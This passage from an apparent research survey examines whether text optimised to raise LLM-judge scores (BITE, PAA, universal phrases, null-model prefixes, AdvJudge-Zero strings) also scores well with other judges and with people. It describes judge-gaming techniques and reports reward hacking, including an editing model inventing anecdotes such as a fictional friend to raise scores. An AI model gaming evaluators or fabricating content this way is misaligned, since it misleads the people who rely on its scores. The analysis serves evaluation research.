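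The main weakness of the explanation is that nobody in these experiments measured plausibility independently of the judges. Without such a measure, "plausible" could mean "likely to be accepted by judges", which would make the explanation true by definition. Human ratings of how convincing the wrong answers look, collected without using the judges' scores, would test it.

Judges also seem to differ greatly in how strongly plausibility affects them. Wang trained a small model against judges of similar size from three families. As training went on, the model got each judge to accept a growing share of the wrong answers that the judge would initially have rejected. This share levelled off at 37% for the most resistant judge and 85% for the least.

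The shared-weakness view is also compatible with much of the evidence that individual judges have peculiar tastes. Yang and colleagues, who developed BITE, describe both a "shared weakness" and preferences on which judges differ. The dispute is over how much of a particular search's gain comes from each. The plausibility model can't settle this, because it assumes that the search makes the text more plausible. A search that uses only one judge's scores can't distinguish a change that would convince every judge from one that works only on that judge.

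## How much of the gain is a better text, and what human readers say

The search may also have made the text better. If so, a second judge should score it higher too, and the gain that carries over isn't evidence of a weakness in that judge. Any gain that disappears under the second judge may never have been an improvement in the text. Scores from LLM judges alone can't show whether the text improved, so the useful evidence comes from baselines, human readers and tasks with known answers.

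### What one plain rewrite gains

As one baseline for BITE, Yang and colleagues asked a helper model to make each answer clearer and more helpful without changing its meaning or adding factual claims. On objective AlpacaEval questions, this single rewrite gained 1.38 points, while BITE gained 2.85. The table gives the rewrite's gain as a percentage of BITE's.

| Questions | Pointwise | Pairwise |
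|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, objective | 48% | 40% |
| AlpacaEval, subjective | 49% | 33% |
| Arena-Hard, objective | 57% | 60% |
| Arena-Hard, subjective | 55% | 43% |

The rewriting baseline shows that a score can rise by one or two points without any search, so a rise of that size is not by itself a sign that someone has exploited the judge. It doesn't show that about half of BITE's gain is better writing, because the two procedures may raise the score for different reasons. The rewrite is not a step in BITE, whose edits include padding, emojis and invented citations, while the helper's rewriting prompt included an instruction to avoid needless length.

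We also don't know whether the rewritten answers were better, because no human readers rated them. The judge's published pointwise prompt mentions evaluation criteria and a scoring rubric but has no place for either, so the judge scored answers without being given a standard for what makes one good.

The gains on objective questions are the most puzzling. If the helper followed its instructions, wrong answers should have stayed wrong, yet scores on Arena-Hard rose by more than two points out of nine. Clearer explanations may deserve that much, or the judge may give polish too much credit. The helper may also have gone beyond its instructions and corrected mistakes. On Arena-Hard, the rewritten answers had an average similarity of 0.87 to the originals, compared with 0.91 for BITE's final answers, so one rewrite changed the content at least as much as 25 rounds of BITE did.

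A judge's preference for text written by language models probably explains little here, since a model also wrote the original answers. It could matter much more when the original author is human. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall utility, compared with 2490 for GPT-5.2's reviews. With a judge like that, a human abstract's rating could rise after any model rewrote it, even if the rewrite was no better. This may explain some of the gain from Kaneko's paraphrases made without feedback.

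### Removing the style again

Yang and colleagues also tested a defence in which a helper model removes stylistic elements from every answer before the judge sees it. These are the average pointwise scores:

| Benchmark | Original | Original, style removed | BITE | BITE, style removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 6.35 | 6.29 | 8.55 | 6.67 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.09 | 5.45 | 8.50 | 5.51 |

BITE's lead over the original answers fell from 2.20 points to 0.38 on AlpacaEval and from 2.41 to 0.06 on Arena-Hard. Nearly all of its gain therefore seems to come from presentation, since more of the lead should have survived if the search had corrected errors or added useful information. The earlier correction for 18 stylistic features removed at most 10% of the gain, so the helper model must be removing aspects of style that those features don't capture.

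Better presentation can still be an improvement. A header can help readers navigate a long answer, and a friendlier tone may suit some questions. The original Arena-Hard answers lost 0.64 points when the helper removed their style, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this defence can suppress legitimate stylistic signals. The test shows that the gain comes from style, but it doesn't measure whether readers would miss that style.

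### Gains that judges from other families confirmed

Some gains do carry over to a different judge. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) optimised the instructions for an AI agent that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A language model read the agent's work and the judges' comments, then rewrote the instructions. The score measured citation quality from 0 to 1, and a wrong answer scored 0. The agent, the rewriting model and the judges all came from OpenAI.

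On 500 tasks on topics the search had not used, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. Claude Opus 4.8 then rescored the work on 12 held-out tasks. The gain was 0.129 with Claude and 0.069 with the OpenAI judges on the same tasks. There was therefore no sign that the original judges had favoured their own model family.

However, 12 tasks are too few to establish full transfer, although the result is compatible with it. The effect size reported for the 500 tasks implies that the change on a single task had a standard deviation of about 0.32. An average over 12 tasks would then have a standard error of about 0.09, which is larger than the OpenAI judges' gain.

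Other results are better evidence that the improvement was real. The share of citations whose links existed in the document collection rose from 0.83 to 0.91 on 200 held-out tasks, and a program can check this without a judge. The new instructions also contained sensible rules, such as putting the answer first and checking that a page supports the claim. On 100 tasks, a version with only the general rules gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt, although a gain as small as 0.047 could be chance.

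This search optimised a prompt rather than a single text, which probably helps the gain transfer. A prompt has to work on many tasks, so a phrase that happens to raise the judge's score for one report helps little. Even so, the gain was 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to select the prompt and only 0.079 on new ones. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to selecting the prompt on a small sample of tasks with a noisy judge.

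The type of feedback also mattered. The average gain on new tasks was +0.075 when the rewriting model received comments on each aspect of the text, but −0.021 when it received only one overall score. Each figure averages only two runs, but the result is a reason for caution about BITE and PAA, which learn only from scores and so are less likely to fix what is wrong with a text.

*ACE* (2026), which is closer to per-instance optimisation, describes a slide editor that corrects its own output with guidance from a GPT-5.5 judge. The corrections raised the score used for guidance by 0.94 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge, 0.61 with Claude and 0.56 with Gemini, so about 60% to 65% of the gain carried over to the other judges. In a control test, noise between runs was at most 0.17 points.

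*ACE* also reports 935 blind judgements by 26 people. On the guiding criterion, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority in 80% of the 41 cases where neither side called a tie. This agreement makes it more likely that the judge was measuring something people care about, but it doesn't measure how much people thought the corrections improved the slides.

### Essays that improved mainly for the judge

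*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared judge and human scores as 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edited 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of the model judged each essay, giving written feedback and scores from 1 to 10 for style, depth, detail, grammar and the essay overall. Another copy rewrote the essay in response. They repeated this five times, always editing the latest version, whereas BITE and PAA build on the highest-scoring versions.

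The judge and the writer could each see either one or three earlier rounds. Running every essay under all four combinations produced 92 sequences of essays per model. Then 23 human annotators rated the essays with the same rubric. Three people rated each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence.

GPT-3.5 and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. After the editing, GPT-3.5's scores were much higher than the annotators', and in the last round the annotators' scores fell while GPT-3.5's levelled off. The annotators agreed that the grammar kept improving, but they thought style, depth and detail either stopped improving after the first edit or got worse in later rounds. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the gap was smaller and the annotators' scores rose towards the end. Pan and colleagues plot these scores without listing them, so the gap is hard to quantify.

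A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, given the same rubric but not the earlier conversation, scored the essays close to the annotators' scores. The inflation therefore came mostly from the conversation that the judge and the writer shared, rather than from the essays becoming fitted to GPT-3.5. When the judge and the writer were given different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge and the annotators was no longer statistically significant.

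This limits what we can learn from the experiment about BITE and PAA, where the judge sees each version without the search history. It also shows that a gain can vanish under a second judge even when both are the same model.

In a published example from GPT-4, the judge's feedback was to add more personal anecdotes. One revision added an invented lonely semester at college, and the next added an invented friend called Lisa, who was a successful lawyer. The judge's score for depth rose from 7 to 9 and then to 10.

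### Optimisation without progress

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied attacks that try to make chatbots give harmful answers. Human ratings of how harmful the answers were stayed largely flat as the optimisation proceeded. The automated judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so this is weaker evidence than Pan and colleagues' essays that optimisation can raise a judge's score while people see no change.

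*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a larger divergence in a contract-review system. One judge checked whether the system's explanations matched those of human reviewers. An optimiser rewrote the system's instructions so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

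Only the comparison with known answers showed that nothing had improved. A second judge that favoured the same vocabulary would also have shown a large gain. Wahi's test sets had only 9 to 100 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Why agreement between judges can't settle it

In the four-part model of a score, quality and shared taste both raise both judges' scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias and noise. In those terms, shared taste is a bias that both judges have.

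Suppose a search raises a text's score by 2.0 points with judge A and 0.6 with judge B, as in the example at the start. The table shows three invented explanations. The last column gives the change that an unbiased reader would report.

| What happened | Quality | Shared bias | A's own bias | Rise with A | Rise with B | Unbiased reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text improved | +0.6 | 0 | +1.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
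| Quality stayed the same | 0 | +0.6 | +1.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The text got worse | −0.4 | +1.0 | +1.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The judges' scores are the same in every row, so we can't use them to work out which row is true. The retained gain is 30% whether the text improved or got worse.

Adding more judges doesn't fully solve this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. This rule removes mistaken approvals by one or two of the models, but not by all three. The paper calls the panel a "stronger reference, not ground truth". *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the same warning about the stronger judge it uses to check gains.

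A gain that disappears under judge B is also ambiguous. B may be bad at recognising clarity, or it may penalise headers that readers find useful, so its score could stay the same even if the text really improved.

### What people and known answers can add

The most direct check is to show people the original and the optimised text in random order, without telling them which is which, and ask which is better. Including the plain rewrite would show whether the search achieved anything that ordinary editing could not. If people preferred the optimised text 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level.

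Yang and colleagues collected no human ratings of the answers, and Kaneko's annotators rated how well the abstracts kept their meaning, not how good they were. We therefore have no direct measure of how much BITE or PAA improved the texts.

Human readers can make the same mistakes as the judges. The annotators who read the edited essay could not know that Lisa was invented. One of BITE's citations is to a fictional book, and a reader who doesn't look it up may find the answer more credible because of it. A blind comparison therefore needs a separate check of any facts the search added.

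*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) surveys methods for making AI search engines more likely to show or cite a web page. It recommends comparing judges with a sample of human ratings and keeping a measure that needs no judge, such as clicks. It warns that circularity is most likely when the same model writes the new text, generates the response and scores it.

For questions with right and wrong answers, correctness is such a measure. In Wang's training experiment, it showed that a judge was accepting more answers while fewer were correct. The same check would be easy to run on BITE's objective questions by marking the answers before and after the search. If scores rose by 2.85 points and the number of correct answers stayed the same, greater accuracy could not explain the rise. The answers might still have become easier to understand, which only human readers can judge.

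## Why the same data can show high or low transfer

Yang and colleagues found that few of the gains from BITE carried over to other judges, while Kaneko found that the gains from PAA did carry over. The two studies optimised different texts in different ways and measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily contradict each other. Even a single set of scores can show high or low transfer, depending on the measure.

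### How the designs of BITE and PAA differ

| | BITE | PAA |
|---|---|---|
| Text edited | Whole chatbot answer | Abstract only, though the judge reads the whole paper |
| Kinds of edit | Eight fixed edits, including padding and invented citations | Any paraphrase that passes filters for meaning and fluency |
| Search budget | 25 versions | About 256 versions |
| Scores per version | One, or two pairwise verdicts with the order swapped | Average of eight |
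| Judges | Five | Three |
| Starting scores | About 6 out of 9 on average, widely spread | Below half of the maximum |
| Transfer measure | Share of successful answers that also succeed with a second judge | Average rating from a different reviewer |

Several of these differences should make PAA's gains look more transferable. Averaging eight scores removes much of the luck from the winner's score, and papers that start with low ratings have plenty of room to rise with any reviewer. The difference in transfer measures should make PAA's gains look less transferable, because the percentage of texts whose scores rise at all is usually higher than the ratio of one average rise to another.

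### One data set and three measures

Suppose that for every text, the search finds a version that judge A scores 2.07 standard deviations above the average version, as in the earlier example with 32 versions. Suppose also that the scores of judges A and B correlate at 0.3 across versions of the same text, which is realistic, since Landesberg measured 0.27 between GPT-5 and the reference scores. Finally, assume that the original is an average version and that one standard deviation equals one point with both judges.

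B's score then rises by 0.3 × 2.07, or 0.62 points on average. The rise varies from text to text with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95. Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The three measures are:

- retained gain = 0.62 / 2.07 = 30%
- share of texts that rise at all with B = Φ(0.62 / 0.95) = 74%
- share that rise by at least one point with B = 1 − Φ((1 − 0.62) / 0.95) = 35%

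One researcher could report that three quarters of the texts transferred, and another that 70% of the gain disappeared. Both would be right.

The measures also have different values when nothing transfers:

| Correlation between A and B | Retained gain | Any rise with B | Rise of at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 74% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 94% | 62% |

If the judges' scores are unrelated, half of the texts will still score higher with judge B by chance. A success rate of 50% would therefore be evidence of no transfer, while retaining 50% of the gain would be substantial transfer.

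In Landesberg's data, GPT-5's measured agreement with the reference depends heavily on how ties are counted. When GPT-5 scored two answers to the same prompt differently, it agreed with the reference about which was better 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half an agreement lowers the figure to 55.2%. Counting ties as failures, as a strict success rate does, would lower it to roughly 20%.

### Whole numbers and ceilings

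In the example, B could give any score, with no upper or lower limit. The next table changes only how B reports its scores, so A's gain stays at 2.07 points.

| How B scores | Retained gain | Any rise | Rise of at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value | 30% | 74% | 35% |
| Whole numbers | 30% | 55% | 55% |
| Steps of two points | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Whole numbers, original one point below B's maximum | 20% | 55% | 55% |
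| Whole numbers, original at B's maximum | −6% | 0% | 0% |

Rounding barely changes the retained gain, because the texts rounded up balance those rounded down. But it turns many small rises into ties, so fewer texts count as rising. It also rounds some rises of between half a point and one point up to a full point, so a larger share of texts pass the stricter threshold.

A ceiling on B's scores has the opposite effect when the original is one point below it. The success rates stay the same, but the retained gain falls because B can't raise the score by more than one point. If the original already has B's top score, the retained gain is slightly negative, even though B's scores would have risen without the ceiling.

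The ceiling can also affect the target judge. BITE's final answers averaged at least 8.5 out of 9 on both chatbot benchmarks. If the scores were whole numbers, at least half of these answers must have received a 9, and the search can't detect improvements beyond that score.

Suppose A in the example scores in whole numbers and its maximum score is one point above the original's score. About 10 of the 32 versions would tie for the top score, and the search would have to pick one of them at random. B's average rise would fall from 0.62 to 0.34 points, and the share of texts whose B score rises would fall from 74% to 64%. Despite this loss, the retained gain would increase slightly, to 34%, because A's reported gain would also shrink, to one point.

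How often ceilings matter depends on the judge. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, found that Qwen3-235B gave most solutions scores near 10 out of 10, whereas two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. BITE also used a Qwen3-235B judge, and a similar ceiling could help explain why answers optimised against other judges rarely succeeded with it. However, BITE raised that judge's scores by about two points when it optimised against it directly, so many of the chatbot answers must have started well below the maximum.

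Judges can also differ greatly in strictness while ranking texts about equally well. In Sunkavalli's study of student essays, all 12 judges had correlations of between 0.47 and 0.56 with human scores, but the strictest and most lenient differed by an average of 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A lenient judge would reach its maximum score sooner, so the same optimised texts could have a lower success rate with it than with a strict judge whose preferences are just as close to A's.

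### Ties and unstable verdicts

A judge can give two texts the same score but still pick one when it compares them directly. In Landesberg's comparison of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of cases when it scored them separately, but called a tie in only 3.9% when it compared them directly. Where the separate scores were equal but the reference favoured one answer, GPT-5 picked that answer in the direct comparison 78.5% of the time. Some texts that show no transfer when scored separately might therefore beat the original in a direct comparison.

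Individual outcomes can also change when the same comparison is repeated. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts three times, with the same instructions and at temperature 0. The average result, on a scale from 0 to 100, stayed within 1.2 points. But between any two runs, the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed for an average of 21.2% of the prompts. Most changes cancelled out in the average. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

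Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved the average by only 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of the prompts. The two judges therefore look interchangeable if only their averages are compared. GPT-4.1 had disagreed with itself about half as often in an earlier pair of runs. Yorke deliberately had the judges compare two closely matched models, so these rates are probably higher than usual. The answers also did not come from a search, but the same instability would affect any transfer rate based on single verdicts.

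The instructions also affect ties. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Only 4.0% of outcomes switched from one winner to the other. A measure that counts ties as failures could therefore fall sharply after a prompt change, even if the judge rarely reversed its preference.

### What counts as success

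Yang and colleagues use two definitions of success. The first counts any strictly higher score. The second, used in their comparison of objective and subjective questions, requires a rise of at least one point for pointwise scores and a flip in favour of the edited answer for pairwise verdicts. They do not say which definition the transfer test uses, though it is presumably the first.

The definitions are identical for single whole-number scores, because the smallest possible rise is one point, but they differ for pairwise judging, where the score averages two verdicts, one for each order of the answers. An answer that lost in both orders and now wins in one has risen from −1 to 0, but has only tied with its opponent. The format matters even with the target judge, where BITE succeeded in 96.0% of pointwise tests and 69.5% of pairwise ones on objective AlpacaEval questions.

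The definition of success would matter much more for PAA. An average of eight ratings can rise by an eighth of a step, so "any rise" would count tiny changes as successes. In Kaneko's analysis of the reviews, every rewritten paper had gained a higher score from its target reviewer. A threshold of one point would be stricter, but how strict would depend on the conference, because one point is two steps on ACL's scale, one step on NeurIPS's and half a step on ICLR's.

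### The missing baseline

Neither study reports how a plain rewrite scored with the second judge. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the transferred gain came from the search.

In Yang and colleagues' pointwise tests, a plain rewrite, done once for clarity, raised the target judge's score by at least one point in 55% to 70% of cases, depending on the benchmark and type of question. If such rewrites did equally well with other judges, a transfer success rate of 60% would be no evidence that the search had found anything that transfers.

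Suppose that a plain paraphrase in the example raises both judges' scores by half a point on average, so the original is now half a point below the average version. With any value allowed again, the optimised text rises by 2.57 points with A and 1.12 with B. The retained gain becomes 44%, and 88% of the texts rise with B. However, 69% of the plain paraphrases would also rise with B. Subtracting the paraphrase's gain from both judges' gains corrects for this:

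net retained gain = (B's rise − B's rise for the plain rewrite) / (A's rise − A's rise for the plain rewrite)

In the example this brings the figure back to 30%.

The table applies a rough version of the same correction to PAA. It subtracts about 0.4 points from both rises, which is how much paraphrases written without feedback gained.

| Model | Rise, same reviewer | Rise, different reviewer | Retained gain | Net retained gain |
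|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 0.8 | 53% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 31% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 61% | 50% |

Transfer is clearly weaker on these figures than it first appeared. The correction is crude because the 0.4 comes from four of the five review forms and Kaneko doesn't break it down by reviewer. If the baseline's ratings include some lucky selection, 0.4 is also too much to subtract from the second reviewer's rise.

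The baseline can also differ between judges, and it was negative for some of the AI reviewers that Li, Wang and colleagues tested.

### An experiment that would settle the conflict

To find out whether BITE's gains transfer less than PAA's, researchers would need to run both searches on the same texts with the same judges. One possible design uses 200 texts, half chatbot answers and half papers, with starting scores spread across the scale. Five judges would take turns as the target, and both searches would get the same query budget, such as 256 scores for each pair of text and target judge.

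Each text would then have 13 versions: the original, ten optimised versions (two searches against each of five judges) and two controls. One control would be a plain paraphrase. The other would have random BITE edits, made without consulting a judge, to show what the edits do before any selection.

After the searches had finished, every judge, including the target, would score every version eight times. The scores from the search itself can't be used here because the winning version may have won partly by chance. Sunkavalli's essay study, in which every judge scored the texts repeatedly, is a good model. The final scoring would take 200 × 13 × 5 × 8 = 104,000 calls, slightly fewer than the 110,571 in that study. The searches would take another 512,000.

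The judges would also have to stay the same throughout. In Sunkavalli's study, switching model versions shifted scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000, and one judge became unavailable before the study ended. Using fixed model versions and rescoring a few unchanged texts at the start and end would help catch such problems. Yorke recommends rerunning every judging setup unchanged, because 2.0% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, depending on the setup.

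The results should include the average rise with each judge, the retained gain with and without the controls, and the success rates for any rise and for a fixed threshold. They should also include the share of ties, the share of texts at each judge's maximum, and the within-instance correlations. With 200 texts, a success rate of 74% would have a standard error of about three percentage points, small enough to distinguish the scenarios in the tables above.

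If the two searches had similar net retained gains under these conditions, the apparent conflict would come mostly from differences in the original studies' measures, texts and budgets. If BITE's gains still transferred less, its edits would be the likely cause. The target judge's new scores would then show how much of any loss came from chance and how much from preferences specific to that judge.

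## Whether reusable tricks transfer better than a single optimised text

BITE and PAA start a new search for every text, so what they find may suit only that text. A universal attack has to work on many texts, which should force the search to drop wording that suits just one. The resulting trick can still depend entirely on the judge used in the search, so success across texts doesn't show that it will work on other judges.

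### What averaging over texts removes

Suppose that adding a phrase to a text changes judge A's score by g + h + t + u:

- g is the phrase's effect on every text with every judge.
- h is its extra effect on every text with judge A only.
- t is its extra effect on this text with every judge.
- u is its extra effect on this text with judge A only.

Assume that the four parts are independent and normally distributed across the candidate phrases, and ignore noise. A search over many texts ranks phrases by their average effect. The parts t and u average out, so the search picks a phrase with a high g + h. On new texts, judge B shares only g, and the formula for the retained gain becomes

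retained gain, many texts = Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(h))

A search over one text picks a phrase with a high g + h + t + u, of which B shares g and t:

retained gain, one text = (Var(g) + Var(t)) / (Var(g) + Var(h) + Var(t) + Var(u))

Two sets of invented variances show that either search can come out ahead:

| Var(g) | Var(h) | Var(t) | Var(u) | One text | Many texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 30% | 67% |
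| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 30% | 20% |

The search over many texts transfers better only if judges agree more about a phrase's general effect than about its effect on a particular text. In the second row they agree less, so averaging over texts makes transfer worse. To remove h, the search would have to average over judges.

Searching over many texts also averages out noise, but a search over one text can do the same by scoring each version several times. With the same number of candidates, the reusable phrase raises A's own score only 55% as much as the single-text search does in the first row (√0.3) and 71% as much in the second (√0.5).

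### Tricks that carry over to new texts

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, built phrases one word at a time. At each step, they tried every word in an English word list and kept the one with the highest average score over 40 news summaries or 24 chatbot replies. The target judge was FlanT5-xl, which has only 3 billion parameters. The resulting four-word phrases, mostly strings of praise, also raised scores on texts not used in the search. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score for overall quality rose from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for replies.

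In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model from 2023 compared this answer with real answers to 805 questions. A handmade answer that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, and so confused the judge about what it was comparing, won 76.8% of the time after the benchmark's correction for length. They then added a prefix and improved it by random search, changing one token at a time and keeping each change that did not reduce the judge's total preference for the answer over ten questions. This raised the win rate to 86.5%.

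The ten questions came from a different, public collection. Zheng and colleagues use "transferable" to mean that the prefix carries over to unseen questions. With two Llama 3 judges, a prefix tuned on other questions won only slightly less often (95.4% and 95.1% of comparisons) than one tuned on the test questions themselves (99.8% and 99.4%).

Transfer between data sets was weaker in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025). Each judge receives a question, a response and the correct answer, and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the response matches. The search takes likely short strings from a judge's next-word probabilities and keeps those that turn a "no" into a "yes" when they replace the whole response. It uses 50 questions from each of four data sets, mostly of maths problems. On average, 36.8% of the strings worked on at least two data sets with the same judge, and 10.0% worked on all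 four. These are shares of strings, so we can't compare them directly with the null model's win rates.

### The same tricks with other judges

The null model's success depended almost entirely on the judge. When Zheng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge the same answers, the optimised version's win rate fell from 86.5% to 0.4%, and the handmade version's fell from 76.8% to 13.5%.

The high win rates with Llama 3 came from a new search against each Llama model, so they don't show that a single text transfers between judges. Without a new search, the handmade answer that had worked on GPT-4 won only 2.9% of comparisons when the 8-billion-parameter Llama was the judge and 0.4% when the 70-billion-parameter one was. The method therefore works on several judges, but it needs a new search for each one.

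Zheng and colleagues suggest that weaker models are less affected because they follow instructions less well. If so, the failure with GPT-3.5 may reflect that model's limits more than any peculiarity of GPT-4, and a stronger second judge might have been easier to fool.

Raina and colleagues' phrases had more mixed results. The table gives average scores for overall quality before and after adding the four-word phrase learned on FlanT5.

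| Judge | Summaries | Retained gain | Replies | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (target) | 3.73 → 4.74 | | 2.93 → 4.63 | |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.74 → 4.44 | 69% | 2.32 → 3.09 | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 → 1.83 | −9% | 1.57 → 1.61 | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 → 3.52 | −24% | 2.57 → 2.36 | −12% |

On average, both kinds of text retain 12% of their gain on the three other judges. This is much less than suggested by the paper's abstract, which says that phrases transferred to unseen models can produce maximum scores whatever the text. Transfer was better when the judges rated only how well a reply continued the conversation, with Mistral's average score rising from 2.01 to 3.27. The paper also reports a large rise for GPT-3.5 on this criterion, but it prints the same figures for FlanT5, so one set is probably a copying error.

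The strings from *AdvJudge-Zero* transferred almost perfectly to one judge and hardly at all to another. The next table shows how often judges accepted a wrong response with strings found on models from the judge's own family or from other families.

| Judge | Same family | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Omni-Judge (based on Llama 3) | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 4.8% | 1.5% |

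These rates overstate how well any one string works, because a question counts as a success if at least one of several hundred strings works. The rates also depend heavily on the second judge. Qwen3-30B accepted one harmless opening word on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the data set. A high transfer rate to a judge like that is no evidence that the search found anything general.

For Omni-Judge, most of the transfer came from formatting. When Li, Wu and Liu removed every string that contained special formatting symbols, role names or words such as "answer" and "yes", the success rate of strings from other families fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. For Qwen3-30B, the same removal lowered the rate only to 94.5%.

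They also took strings found on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and tested them on a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion. Adding a string raised the share of known bad responses that scored at least 4 out of 5 from 37.7% to 80.9%. But the 80.9% is an average over the best string of each length, chosen after the larger model had scored them, so a string picked beforehand would probably do worse.

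### When more searching hurts transfer

Raina and colleagues' results for replies show what happens as a phrase grows:

| Words added | FlanT5-xl | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.93 | 2.57 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 3.61 | 3.14 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 3.13 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 4.42 | 3.61 | 3.40 |
| 4 | 4.63 | 2.36 | 3.09 |

A three-word phrase raised GPT-3.5's score by 70% as much as it raised FlanT5's. Adding a fourth word raised FlanT5's score by another 0.21 points but lowered GPT-3.5's by 1.25, to below where it had started. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases may begin to overfit the target judge.

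The null model follows the same pattern. Random search raised its win rate by 9.7 percentage points with GPT-4 but lowered it by 13.1 with GPT-3.5.

In both cases the search averaged over many texts, and the result still worked on new texts with the target judge, so the loss can't come from overfitting to particular texts. In the model above, the later steps raised h while lowering the score with the second judge. The two cases are good evidence that a search over many texts can still produce something partly specific to the target judge. However, each case involves a single phrase or prefix, and an unlucky word could have had an unusual effect on GPT-3.5.

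### A trained writer that kept most of its gain

The best transfer came from a method that adds no fixed phrase. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write preambles, extra instructions placed before a question. A second model, with fixed weights, read the preamble and answered the question. A judge, Command R+, scored the answer from 1 to 10 without seeing the preamble, and this score was the reward for the preamble writer.

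On unseen questions from the benchmark MT-Bench, the attack raised the average score from 7.29 to 7.93 with Command R+ as the judge, and from 7.58 to 8.07 with GPT-3.5, which took no part in the training. The gain with GPT-3.5 was 77% of the gain with Command R+ (0.49 against 0.64), though given the variation between the five runs, it could be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. Alazraki and colleagues describe the attack as equally effective on both judges, which slightly overstates the result. They also tested only one other judge, with one answering model.

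They also applied five older tricks to the same model's answers. These tricks involve no new search, so the results show how well reusable tricks work when the answers and judges stay the same.

| Trick | Change with Command R+ | Change with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preambles | +0.64 | +0.49 |
| Presenting the answer as a polished revision | +0.32 | +0.13 |
| Raina and colleagues' phrase | +0.12 | −0.25 |
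| Invented citation | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Claim that most people approve | +0.03 | −0.11 |
| Extra length | +0.02 | −0.22 |

All six are reusable, but only two raised the score with both judges. Being reusable is clearly not enough for a trick to transfer.

The preambles may have done better because they changed how the model wrote its answers instead of adding text to finished ones. Accuracy on maths and reasoning questions was 25% both with and without the preambles. But the answers written with them had clearer paragraphs and explanatory headers, and Alazraki and colleagues think this layout may explain the higher scores. That would fit Soumik's finding that all five of his judges favoured Markdown, most of them strongly. On this account, the preambles transferred because both judges favour the same kind of formatting.

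BITE's edits include padding, invented citations and claims of agreement. In the table, applying such tricks to every answer barely changed Command R+'s scores, whereas BITE gained one to two points by choosing and combining edits for each answer. Much of BITE's gain may therefore come from fitting the edits to the text, or from scores that were high by chance. However, the two studies used different judges and questions, and BITE also had other edits to choose from.

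### Scoring and comparing

Reusable phrases have much less effect when a judge compares two texts. Raina and colleagues ran separate searches against FlanT5 as a pairwise judge. Adding a four-word phrase to one text in each pair raised its average probability of winning from 50% to between 51.3% and 57.1%, depending on the data set and criterion. The phrases had at most a mild effect on other judges.

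Raina and colleagues' first explanation is that the judge has to compare the altered text with an unaltered one, so the phrase has to work whatever the other text is. They also considered that the judge sees every pair in both orders, so the same phrase has to push it towards the first text in one order and the second in the other. To test this, they fixed the order and searched again, but the phrases worked only slightly better, if at all, so the order is probably not the main reason.

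Pairwise comparison doesn't protect a judge from every reusable trick. The null model won 86.5% of its tests by disrupting the prompt that held the two answers, so the judge was no longer making the intended comparison. This weakness is different from a bias toward certain words, and it has little to do with how well a text is written.

### Is it the scope or the method?

The next table places the studies on both axes and adds three searches over single texts.

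| Study | What the method produces | New texts, same judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|
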